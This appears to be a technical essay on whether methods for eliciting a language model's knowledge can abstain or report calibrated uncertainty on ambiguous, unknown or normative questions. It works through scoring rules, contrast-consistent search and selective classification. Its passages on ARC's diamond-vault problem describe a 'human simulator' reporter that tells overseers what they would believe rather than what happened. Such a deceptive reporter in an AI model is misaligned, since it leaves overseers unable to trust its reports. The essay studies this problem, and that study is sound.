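# Appropriate uncertainty on ambiguous inputs: can elicitation methods learn to abstain?

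## Questions a model cannot settle, and methods for drawing out what it knows

Elicitation methods try to get a language model to report what it knows by prompting it, training it or reading its internal state. Researchers develop them mainly for questions whose answers people cannot check. But most tests of these methods have used questions with a definite answer that the model can give. It is therefore unclear what a method does or should return when the model's knowledge does not determine an answer.

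Suppose someone gives a model three claims and asks whether each is true. The first is a worked solution to a school problem, which concludes that twelve boxes of eight pencils at five cents a pencil cost $4.80. A capable model can check the arithmetic and confirm it. The second claim is that a village of a few hundred people lies in a particular district. This is either true or false, but the village's name may have appeared only twice in the model's training text, or never. The third is that the law ought to protect a right to strike, which has no agreed answer. A method that allows only "true" or "false" will still produce an answer for all three claims.

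### How a question can be unsettled

In the village example, the fact exists but the model doesn't know it. The claim about the right to strike is normative, meaning that it concerns what ought to be done. A question can also be unsettled because its wording allows several answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "She watched the man with binoculars". No amount of knowledge about English can determine who had the binoculars.

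Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, call all such questions "impossible tasks". Grouping them is convenient for an experiment, but they need different remedies. A map can answer the question about the village, and a follow-up question can clear up the one about the binoculars, but neither helps much with the one about the right to strike. Disagreement does not reliably show that a claim is normative. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, count among hard problems those where equally expert people disagree about the solution but agree that an objective one exists.

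Statisticians sort uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as with the village. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the outcome itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin, for which no further data improves on a forecast of 50%. They add that the distinction has limits, which soon become apparent with unsettled questions. Their scheme counts ambiguous input as aleatoric, even though the person who asked can clear it up in a sentence. Normative claims fit neither category well. No event can test a claim about the right to strike the way a long run of tosses tests a forecast about a coin.

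A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. If a model is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap in that bin is 30 points. Miscalibrated neural networks are usually overconfident. Developers can train for calibration with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for reporting the true probability.

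Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know" about the village. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 8 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%. If it withholds its 30 least certain answers, and 6 of the 8 errors are among them, coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 4%. Selective risk can be calculated only if every answer is right or wrong, so a verdict on the right to strike raises coverage but has an unknown effect on selective risk.

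### Where the answer comes from

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next token. A method can therefore look for the model's answer in either the activations or the probabilities.

The simpler place to look is the output. A researcher ends the prompt with a question such as "Is this solution correct?" and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Canavan and colleagues use the difference between the two log-probabilities as a truth score, which is higher when the statement is more likely true. If "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" has 20%, the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are equal, the score is zero.

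A probe uses the model's activations instead. The simplest kind has one weight for each activation, and its score is the weighted sum. The weights define a direction, and training looks for one that separates true statements from false ones. Many probes use contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with "yes" at the end and once with "no". The researcher takes the activations at the last token of each version, then subtracts the average over all "yes" versions from the "yes" activations and the average over all "no" versions from the "no" activations. This is meant to cancel the effect of the word itself. The truth score is the difference between the two results, measured along the probe's direction.

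Researchers use probes because a model's activations and its output can disagree. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments on "quirky" language models in which linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the output was wrong. In the village example, the activations may contain no answer, but the probe still produces a number.

A model may also have some information about what it doesn't know. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and larger models did this better. But calibration in that study, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, was worse on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike the training data, which are the tasks elicitation is meant for.

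### Why people want elicitation methods

Developers usually steer a model with human labels, which are either example answers for it to imitate or ratings of its outputs. Labels include the mistakes of the people who make them. Hase and colleagues report that people who hold or are studying for a doctorate can err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems, even though these problems have objective answers. A model can also learn from ratings to produce false claims that people like.

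In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI system's safety. They argue that training for human approval on such tasks concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. As possible solutions, they suggest either improving oversight, for example by splitting a task into parts that people can check, or training on easier tasks and relying on what the model learns to carry over to the harder ones.

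That second idea, easy-to-hard generalization, keeps correct labels but collects them only where people can supply them. Hase and colleagues measured its success as a ratio, (easy − none) / (hard − none), where each term is accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy labels, hard labels or no labels. If a model scores 50% with no labels, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap. Across four sets of science, maths and trivia questions, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. They hypothesize that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. However, accuracy is a poor measure of how confident the model is in an answer. In one of their examples, Llama 2 70B moved to the correct option on a four-option, university-level computer science question after seeing four high-school examples. It gave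 that option a probability of 27.1%, against 26.7% and 26.3% for the next two. The answer is scored as correct on the benchmark, and a reader who sees only the chosen option can't tell that three options were nearly tied.

Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels. It assumes that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth or mathematical correctness, so a method only needs to single out the right one. Contrast-consistent search, an early example, trains a probe to give confident and opposite scores to the two halves of a contrast pair. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from a handful of random labels and search for a full set in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. They then train the model on those labels. On a set of common misconceptions and a set of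 school maths problems, this matched training on correct labels. The most persuasive result comes from a more unusual task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators, and again matched training on the true answers. All three tasks had an answer key, and the model evidently had the relevant knowledge.

### The 2021 report and its border cases

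*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021, gave the problem its name. It describes a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery, and part of that system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. A sequence can lead to a picture of a safe diamond either because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict the picture correctly when there has been tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The task is to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions about what the predictor has inferred.

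The first plan is easy-to-hard generalization, which trains the reporter on scenes so simple that people are sure what happened. Two different reporters do perfectly in this training. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe. They agree on every training example but give different answers when a theft leaves no trace a person could see. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved more generally that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

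The argument covers only questions that have an answer. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation. They count a training method as failing only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. A blind guess about the village would not count as a failure.

Their framework can naturally represent missing knowledge. One appendix gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Each question is about the probability that some object is at some location, and the ideal reporter answers by adding up the probabilities of all the histories in which the object is there. If the predictor is unsure of the facts, the reporter gives a middling probability, which seems right.

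Human concepts that match nothing definite in the model are harder. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Its report gives the example of miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Suppose the human overseers believe in miasma and the AI's model contains viruses. When ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests, it should answer that there was none. But they would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of a training method. They write that the human concept is too poor for unambiguous statements, and that saying what the AI ought to do is a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

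They treat a strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch in much the same way. There is no clear answer to whether it is really a strawberry, but there is one to how it got onto the plate. They would let the AI describe events entirely beyond human concepts as chance. In a footnote, they concede that they cannot precisely specify the functions that should link the model's concepts to human ones, or say why such functions should exist.

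The same restriction applies to the training data. In the paper's sketch, people ask only questions that they think have unambiguous answers. One proposed loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) applies only when a person finds an answer unambiguously worse than some alternative. The paper notes a problem with this. If the diamond does stay in the room, a forecast of 10% was not obviously worse than one of 90%. According to the paper, a different set-up that draws many samples from the model should avoid this problem. That set-up is unlikely to help with questions on which people are never confident. The loss on those questions is zero whatever the reporter answers, so training on them teaches it nothing about when to abstain.

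Friedl and colleagues build the restriction into their definition, in which every question refers to one variable and the answer reports its value. The definition allows for an agent that doesn't know the value. In their example, a weather reporter whose wind gauge has jammed relies instead on its other measurements or on how often the wind blows. But an ambiguous question refers to more than one variable, and a normative claim arguably refers to none.

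Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to unambiguous questions because keeping people safe may require no more than that. By the time it is ambiguous whether humans are alive and healthy, they argue, something has already gone wrong. This argument is persuasive for a vault, but less so for the research judgements that Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to take over, many of which are borderline.

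### Errors that nobody sees

Elicitation methods are most useful where correct labels do not exist, which is also where nobody can measure the methods' errors. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failures. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. It could do well on school maths, be deployed, and seem adequate until it failed catastrophically.

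An experiment by Wen and colleagues is a small, harmless example. They pretended to prefer poems about the sun, built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and had their method decide which poem in each pair was better. The answer key followed this preference, which the model could not know, and the method did no better than guessing. The researchers could see that because they had made up the rule themselves. Someone who didn't know the rule would have had a verdict on every pair, from a search designed to make the verdicts consistent with one another.

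Mistakes about matters of fact may still be caught later, when somebody checks a map. Bowkis and colleagues credit this sort of correction with much of the progress of science, but doubt that AI safety work can count on it, since the error might come to light only after a dangerous system is in use. A confident verdict on the right to strike does not get even that late check. Its truth score can be as high as the score for the pencils, and a reader cannot tell from the scores that only the one for the pencils rests on anything the model knows.

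## Theory: what a calibrated model should output

### When to answer

Suppose a model's answer about the village has a 60% chance of being right. Whether the model should give it depends on how costly a mistake would be. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, express this cost as a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

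p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

Answering therefore beats abstaining only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so it takes almost six correct answers to make up for one mistake. The answer about the village has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.85, or −0.25, so the model should say it doesn't know. With t at 0.5, the expected score is +0.1, so it should answer.

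Over a set of questions, the average score is the coverage multiplied by (1 − selective risk − t). At a threshold of 0.85, the earlier system with 80% coverage and 10% selective risk scores 0.04, and withholding its 30 least certain answers raises the score to 0.055. At a threshold of 0.5, withholding the same answers lowers the score from 0.32 to 0.23. Terven and colleagues point out that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.85, a model that gives the village answer a 0.9 chance of being right when the true chance is 0.6 will answer and lose points on average.

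C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the same rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on cheques. Worn print can make one character look like another, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints this paper and a sequel from 1970. Chow assigned a loss to errors, to rejections and to correct readings. The expected loss is lowest if the machine rejects a character whenever the probability of its best guess falls below

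(loss from an error − loss from a rejection) / (loss from an error − loss from a correct reading).

With the rewards above, the three losses are t, 0 and −(1 − t), and the fraction equals t.

The sequel describes the trade-off between errors and rejections. Some rejected answers would have been right, so each rejection removes less than one error on average. On yes/no questions, the first answers rejected as the threshold rises have a probability close to 0.5, and about half of them are wrong. When the threshold reaches 0.9, the machine rejects nine correct answers for each further error it avoids.

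Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without finding out which answers were wrong. This would be ideal for elicitation, where nobody can check the answers, but it requires exact probabilities, as does the rejection rule itself. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. On a yes/no question, that might mean accepting "yes" only if its probability is at least 0.9 and "no" only if its probability is at least 0.8. Setting these thresholds requires labelled examples, which unsupervised elicitation doesn't have.

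Some training experiments use a simpler reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The expected score of answering is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. On a question with four options, this can make abstention worthwhile. Llama 2 70B's most likely option on the computer science question had a probability of 27.1%, so choosing it has an expected score of about −0.46. But on a yes/no question, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the likelier answer has a probability of at least 0.5 and abstaining can never score better than choosing it. A model that maximised this reward could therefore still answer every yes/no question, even when both answers were equally likely.

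A developer can make abstaining the better choice on yes/no questions by raising the penalty for errors, or by counting both "yes" and "no" as errors when a question has no settled answer. With the second method, abstaining scores better than answering at any threshold, but somebody has to decide beforehand which questions have no settled answer.

### Reporting a probability truthfully

An abstention reveals only that the probability was below somebody's threshold. If the model reports the probability itself, each reader can apply a threshold of their own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The score is a penalty equal to (a − q)², where q is the stated probability of being right and a is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty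 is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it reports 0.6, 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.40 if it reports 1. If the penalty were the distance between q and a instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1, so the model would score better by overstating its confidence.

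Damani and colleagues add this penalty to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. They prove that a model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it, even though this avoids the penalty. With a truthful q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The proof does not work for every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, a truthful answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19 (0.5 − 0.69). An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets a higher reward of 0.

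Calibration alone is a poor target. Suppose that half the statements in a set are true and a model gives every one of them a probability of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't help distinguish true statements from false ones, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. A second model gives 0.9 to half of the statements, of which 90% are true, and 0.1 to the rest, of which 10% are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its outputs separate most of the true statements from the false ones. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. However, 0.25 is also the best achievable average on tosses of a fair coin, so the score alone does not show whether a model missed available information or the outcomes were unpredictable.

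### Ignorance and fair coins

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains why a calibrated probability doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from a random outcome or from the model's lack of information. A model can output 50% for heads because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish two kinds of coin whose opposite biases average to 50%. Both forecasts are calibrated, since heads comes up half the time in each case. If the training data includes only one toss of each coin, it can't separate the two cases either, because both produce equal numbers of heads and tails.

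Their solution is to collect two independent answers to each question. They train the model to predict both, and let it see the first before it predicts the second. If the model already knows the odds, the first answer is no help. If it improves its forecast by looking, it was missing something. They measure the gap as

P(first answer is y) × [P(second is y, given that the first was y) − P(first is y)].

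For a fair coin, seeing heads leaves the forecast for the next toss at 50%, so the measure is zero. If half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, one toss reveals which kind of coin it is, and the measure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If half the coins favour heads by 80 to 20 and half favour tails by the same margin, seeing heads raises the forecast of a second head from 50% to 68%, and the measure is 0.09. Its square root, 0.3, is the distance between each coin's true probability and the model's 50% forecast. Johnson and colleagues prove that whenever a model is calibrated on pairs of answers, the measure gives the variance of the true probabilities around its forecast.

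*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) extends the idea from two answers to any number. In the paper's example, a model looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. Either the scan is ambiguous, or it is clear and the model cannot read it. If two doctors label each scan independently, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of labels equally often, while clear ones produce only "yes, yes" and "no, no".

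A higher-order predictor reports a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one. For the ambiguous scans, every probability in the mixture is 50%. For the clear scans, half are 0% and half are 100%. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for an even chance and zero for a certainty. Both mixtures average to 50%, so the total uncertainty is one bit in each case. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the probabilities in the mixture, and the remainder is epistemic. The uncertainty is therefore all aleatoric for the ambiguous scans and all epistemic for the clear ones.

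Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a higher-order calibrated predictor, meaning one whose mixtures match the real ones, correctly estimates aleatoric uncertainty on average over all the cases that get the same prediction. The uncertainty for any one scan may differ from that estimate. The error in the estimated mixture shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels per scan. Two labels per scan are enough if one measures uncertainty with a quantity based on the Brier score instead of entropy. A second label is impossible to get for some questions, such as how a patient's illness will turn out, because there is only one outcome.

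Pairs of answers would clearly distinguish two of the earlier examples. Two residents of the village would name the same district, so a model that was unsure of the district could predict the second answer much better after seeing the first. Two readers of the sentence about the binoculars might well choose different meanings, and if a model already had the right probability for each meaning, seeing the first reader's choice wouldn't improve its prediction of the second.

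The right to strike is a harder case. If a model already predicts that 60% of people support it, one person's answer doesn't change its prediction for the next. By this method, the model has nothing left to learn, which is true of public opinion but doesn't settle what the law should protect. Even on factual questions, the method can only estimate how people will answer, so a second person's answer doesn't solve the problem when no human can check whether it is right. If two doctors learned the same mistake, for example, they will agree, and the model will learn to give the wrong answer with certainty.

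### Abstaining where hypotheses disagree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a different approach, which does not need probabilities. A learner starts with a set of candidate rules, or hypotheses, and a sample of correctly labelled examples. It discards every hypothesis that gets an example wrong. It then answers a new question if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise abstains.

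If the true rule is among the hypotheses and no label is wrong, this learner never makes a mistake, because the true rule always survives and any unanimous answer must agree with it. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other method that guarantees zero errors can answer more questions. If a method answers "yes" to a question where a surviving hypothesis gives "no", that hypothesis could still be the true rule, so the method can't guarantee zero errors.

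The price is coverage. For a finite set of hypotheses and m examples, the paper guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a coverage of at least

1 − (1/m) × [0.69 × (number of hypotheses) + ln(1/δ)].

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the learner answers at least 93% of questions. With 100 examples, the guarantee falls to 28%. If there are fewer possible questions than hypotheses, the formula uses the number of questions instead. The number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses, whereas in ordinary learning, which allows a few errors, it has to grow only with the logarithm of that number.

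Coverage can be much lower when the set of hypotheses is infinite. The paper constructs a case in which the hypotheses are all the straight lines that could divide a plane into "yes" and "no", and the examples lie on two facing arcs. The learner's coverage is zero however many examples it sees. The guarantees are better for easier data, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters.

Real labels contain mistakes, and the true rule may not be among the hypotheses. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, allow for both problems, but their guarantee is weaker. Under certain statistical conditions, a learner that may abstain on some questions can match the best available hypothesis on the rest, though that hypothesis may itself make errors. The method is hard to compute, so they approximate it.

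In ARC's vault, the direct translator and the human simulator would both survive, so the learner would abstain on thefts that leave no visible trace. This is much safer than trusting whichever reporter training produced. But people wanted a reporter for these cases, and more training examples of scenes that people understand would not help.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a setting in which an adversary chooses questions one at a time, and the learner must answer each accurately or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it observes the correct answer or, in noisy problems, evidence about it. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run. The probability of failure must stay below a set limit, and the number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also be limited.

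With a finite set of hypotheses and no noise, the learner can again answer only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Each time it says "I don't know", it is told the correct answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. With n hypotheses, it therefore says "I don't know" at most n − 1 times. In the paper's example, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict whether tonight's crowd will fight. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner will say "I don't know" at most 89 times, compared with up to 1,024 for someone who memorises each possible crowd separately. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, which explains the framework to people working on AI alignment, describes the hypotheses as 100 experts, one of whom is reliable.

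A learner that refuses to guess may have to abstain very often. Suppose it is learning a rule of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", where the conditions come from a list of n. If it guesses "no" when unsure, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but if it is not allowed to make mistakes, the number of times it has to say "I don't know" can grow exponentially with n.

The framework distinguishes not knowing a coin's probability of heads from knowing that it is close to 0.5. A learner that must estimate this probability to within 0.1, with 95% reliability, outputs "I don't know" for the first 185 tosses. If the coin is fair, it then outputs a number close to 0.5.

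But the learner makes progress only because it receives an answer after each "I don't know". When it abstains on a question about the right to strike, there is no correct answer to give it. If it receives no answer, it keeps abstaining without limit. If a person supplies an opinion instead, Li and colleagues' algorithm would discard every hypothesis inconsistent with that opinion.

### What to say about a normative claim

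What a model should say about the right to strike depends partly on a dispute in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If they are correct, the claim about the right to strike resembles the one about the village, and a model could reasonably give it a probability of 0.7. Other philosophers think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, in which case no probability of truth is correct. Developers have to choose an output format while this dispute is unresolved.

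The easiest choice for an ambiguous claim is 0.5. Any method that produces a probability can output it, and it favours neither side. It is also the safest choice if somebody later labels the claim, because the Brier penalty is 0.25 whichever label they choose, while any other number risks a larger one. If the threshold for answering is above 0.5, the method will abstain.

However, an answer of 0.5 looks the same as a forecast for a coin toss, and a model cannot coherently give it to every contested claim. Consider three claims: that the top rate of income tax ought to be below 40%, between 40% and 50%, or above 50%. At most one can be true, but giving each a probability of 0.5 makes the total 1.5.

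A third value, "neither", avoids this problem. The model divides its probability among "true", "false" and "neither", and can give 90% to the last. This also distinguishes the right to strike from the village example, where either "true" or "false" is correct and an uncertain model should divide its probability between them. Some researchers train three-class probes to do this, but someone must label examples of "neither", and the boundary is unclear. "The minimum wage ought to rise because it reduces poverty" combines a normative claim with a factual one that economists can study. A model that learned to answer "neither" on every politically controversial subject would do so even for factual claims it could otherwise classify correctly. A moral realist would also object that answering "neither" to normative claims assumes they have no truth value.

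A range of probabilities can express ignorance without claiming there is no answer. A fair coin gets the range 0.5 to 0.5, and a coin of unknown bias gets 0 to 1. Ahdritz and colleagues show how a higher-order calibrated predictor can produce sets that contain the true probability with a chosen frequency. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' method suggested eliciting claims such as "the probability of X happening is between 0.4 and 0.5", so that even a method with poorly calibrated scores could help with forecasting.

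Both proposals suit forecasts better than normative claims, because a normative claim may have no true probability for the range to contain. A range from 0 to 1 can't be wrong, but it is uninformative. A range also doesn't determine whether to answer. If it runs from 0.7 to 0.95 and the threshold is 0.85, a cautious reader will use the lower end and abstain, but the threshold rule doesn't require this.

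When wording is ambiguous, a clarifying question is often best. Suppose a sentence has two equally likely meanings, and the answer for one is wrong for the other. If the model would be right 95% of the time when it knew the intended meaning, an immediate answer has a 47.5% chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.85, answering immediately has an expected score of −0.375, and abstaining scores 0. Asking first raises the expected score to 0.10, so it is worthwhile if the delay and annoyance lower the score by less than 0.10.

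Asking the person what they mean can help with a question about the right to strike if they wanted to know whether a particular country's law protects it. If they wanted to know whether people ought to have that right, their reply may show only which answer they would like to hear. Clarification is not possible when an elicitation method scores thousands of statements automatically, because no one is there to answer.

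The model could instead describe the main positions, for example that supporters regard strikes as workers' only real bargaining power and that opponents point to the harm to people who depend on the service. This is the most useful output for someone who wants to think the question through. It also turns part of the problem back into one that elicitation can handle, because "opponents of the right point to the harm to third parties" is a factual claim that can be checked.

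But a program that filters or ranks statements needs a truth score and cannot use an account of positions directly. Someone also has to decide which positions to include and how much space each deserves, which is partly a normative judgement. If applied to a factual question, such as the price of pencils, the same format would wrongly present it as having two sides. A system that serves both programs and people could output "neither" as the score and the account as the text, if it can first recognise which claims are normative.

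## Theory: what elicitation objectives reward when the answer is not settled

An elicitation method can return a middling score or "neither" only if its objective, the quantity that training or search optimises, allows such an output. Many unsupervised objectives discourage these outputs. Their designers wanted confident answers to questions with a settled answer, but the objectives favour confidence even when the answer is not settled.

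### Contrast-consistent search

The objective of contrast-consistent search (CCS) is short enough to work through by hand. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the method for yes/no questions with a well-defined answer, such as whether 22 + 59 equals 237. It uses the activations of contrast pairs, with the "yes" and "no" averages subtracted. A probe turns the activations for each version of a question into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that this version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

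[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when p(yes) and p(no) add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when either of them is 0. The final score is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and a score above 0.5 counts as "yes". The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten data sets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels.

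When a model cannot settle a question and the probe outputs 0.5 for both versions, the consistency loss is zero and the confidence loss is 0.25. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 have a total loss of 0.04, and outputs of 1 and 0 have none. Expressing complete uncertainty therefore gets the worst score of any pair of outputs that add up to 1. Burns and colleagues give the formula but not these figures. They say the confidence loss can be read as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. This assumption is safe for arithmetic, but applying it to the right to strike takes a side in the metaethical dispute.

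The loss doesn't force every question to one side, however. If the two versions of a question have identical activations after the subtraction, the probe has to give both the same number, k. The loss is then (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest, at 0.20, when k is 0.4. The final score is the average of k and 1 − k, which is 0.5. The loss therefore rewards confidence by favoring directions along which the activations of the two versions already differ.

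If a probe is trained on 60 maths solutions and 40 political claims, a direction that gives the maths pairs 0.9 and 0.1 and the political pairs 0.5 and 0.5 has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.106. Another direction separates the maths pairs equally well and also gives the political pairs 0.9 and 0.1, perhaps according to whether a trade unionist would agree. Its loss is 0.01, so training favours it. Even a direction that gives every pair 0.7 and 0.3 has a lower loss (0.09) than the first direction. If 60 of the 100 items were political, a direction that separated only the political pairs would have a lower loss (0.106) than one that separated only the maths pairs (0.154).

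These figures come from applying the formula to an invented data set, and a direction that splits both kinds of item might not exist. But a large model's activations contain thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on 100 pairs can split them in many different ways.

### Features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth even when every question has an answer. For any way of sorting questions into two groups, such as by whether they mention a fruit, a probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of each question in one group, and the reverse in the other.

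Their other theorem starts from an arbitrary probe, which may be uncertain. Replacing both outputs on any question with 1 minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, leaves the loss unchanged. Doing this on selected questions can turn the probe into a classifier that gives any desired set of verdicts. The proof needs a small correction to the loss, because the original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Under the original formula, changing outputs of 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.40.

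The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and used several unsupervised methods to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was high without the added words and about 50% with them. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

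In a more realistic version, they told the model that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt. In a model trained to follow requests (instruction tuning), the effect appeared only after they repeated the opinion several times. But probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations did contain the right answer, and the unsupervised methods found a more prominent feature instead.

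All these reviews had a sentiment to find, but a political claim may have no truth value, so a rival feature may have nothing to displace. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of different political groups, because this helps them predict internet text. A group's beliefs are also mostly consistent. For example, people who think the law should protect strikes reject the claim that it shouldn't. A probe that tracked one party's beliefs could therefore have a very low CCS loss on political claims.

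### Methods that label every item

Principal component analysis (PCA) has no explicit term for confidence. It takes the difference between the two halves of each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. An item's position along that direction is its truth score, and the sign gives its label. If the positive and negative scores balance, an item at zero adds nothing to the variance. Suppose they do balance, and one direction places 60 maths items at +2 or −2 and 40 political claims at 0, while another places the maths items at +1 or −1 and the political claims at +3 or −3. The variances are 2.4 and 4.2. PCA therefore selects the second direction, which gives the political claims scores three times as large as those of the maths items.

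Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the labelling method of Wen and colleagues, works with labels instead of activations. It scores a set of labels by

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it whichever label the model finds more likely in view of the existing ones, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally when it falls, though less often as the search goes on. The margin doesn't matter when it chooses a label. An item with a 51% probability of being "true" gets the label "true", which then counts as evidence about the next item.

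The score also improves if the labels on unsettled questions follow a pattern. A political claim's label contributes ln 0.5, or −0.69, if it is as hard to predict as a coin toss, but only −0.05 if the model can predict it from the other labels with 95% probability. Over 40 claims, the pattern adds about 26 points before the weighting by α. Labelling every left-wing claim "true" and every right-wing one "false" would provide such a pattern, as would doing the reverse or labelling every political claim "false".

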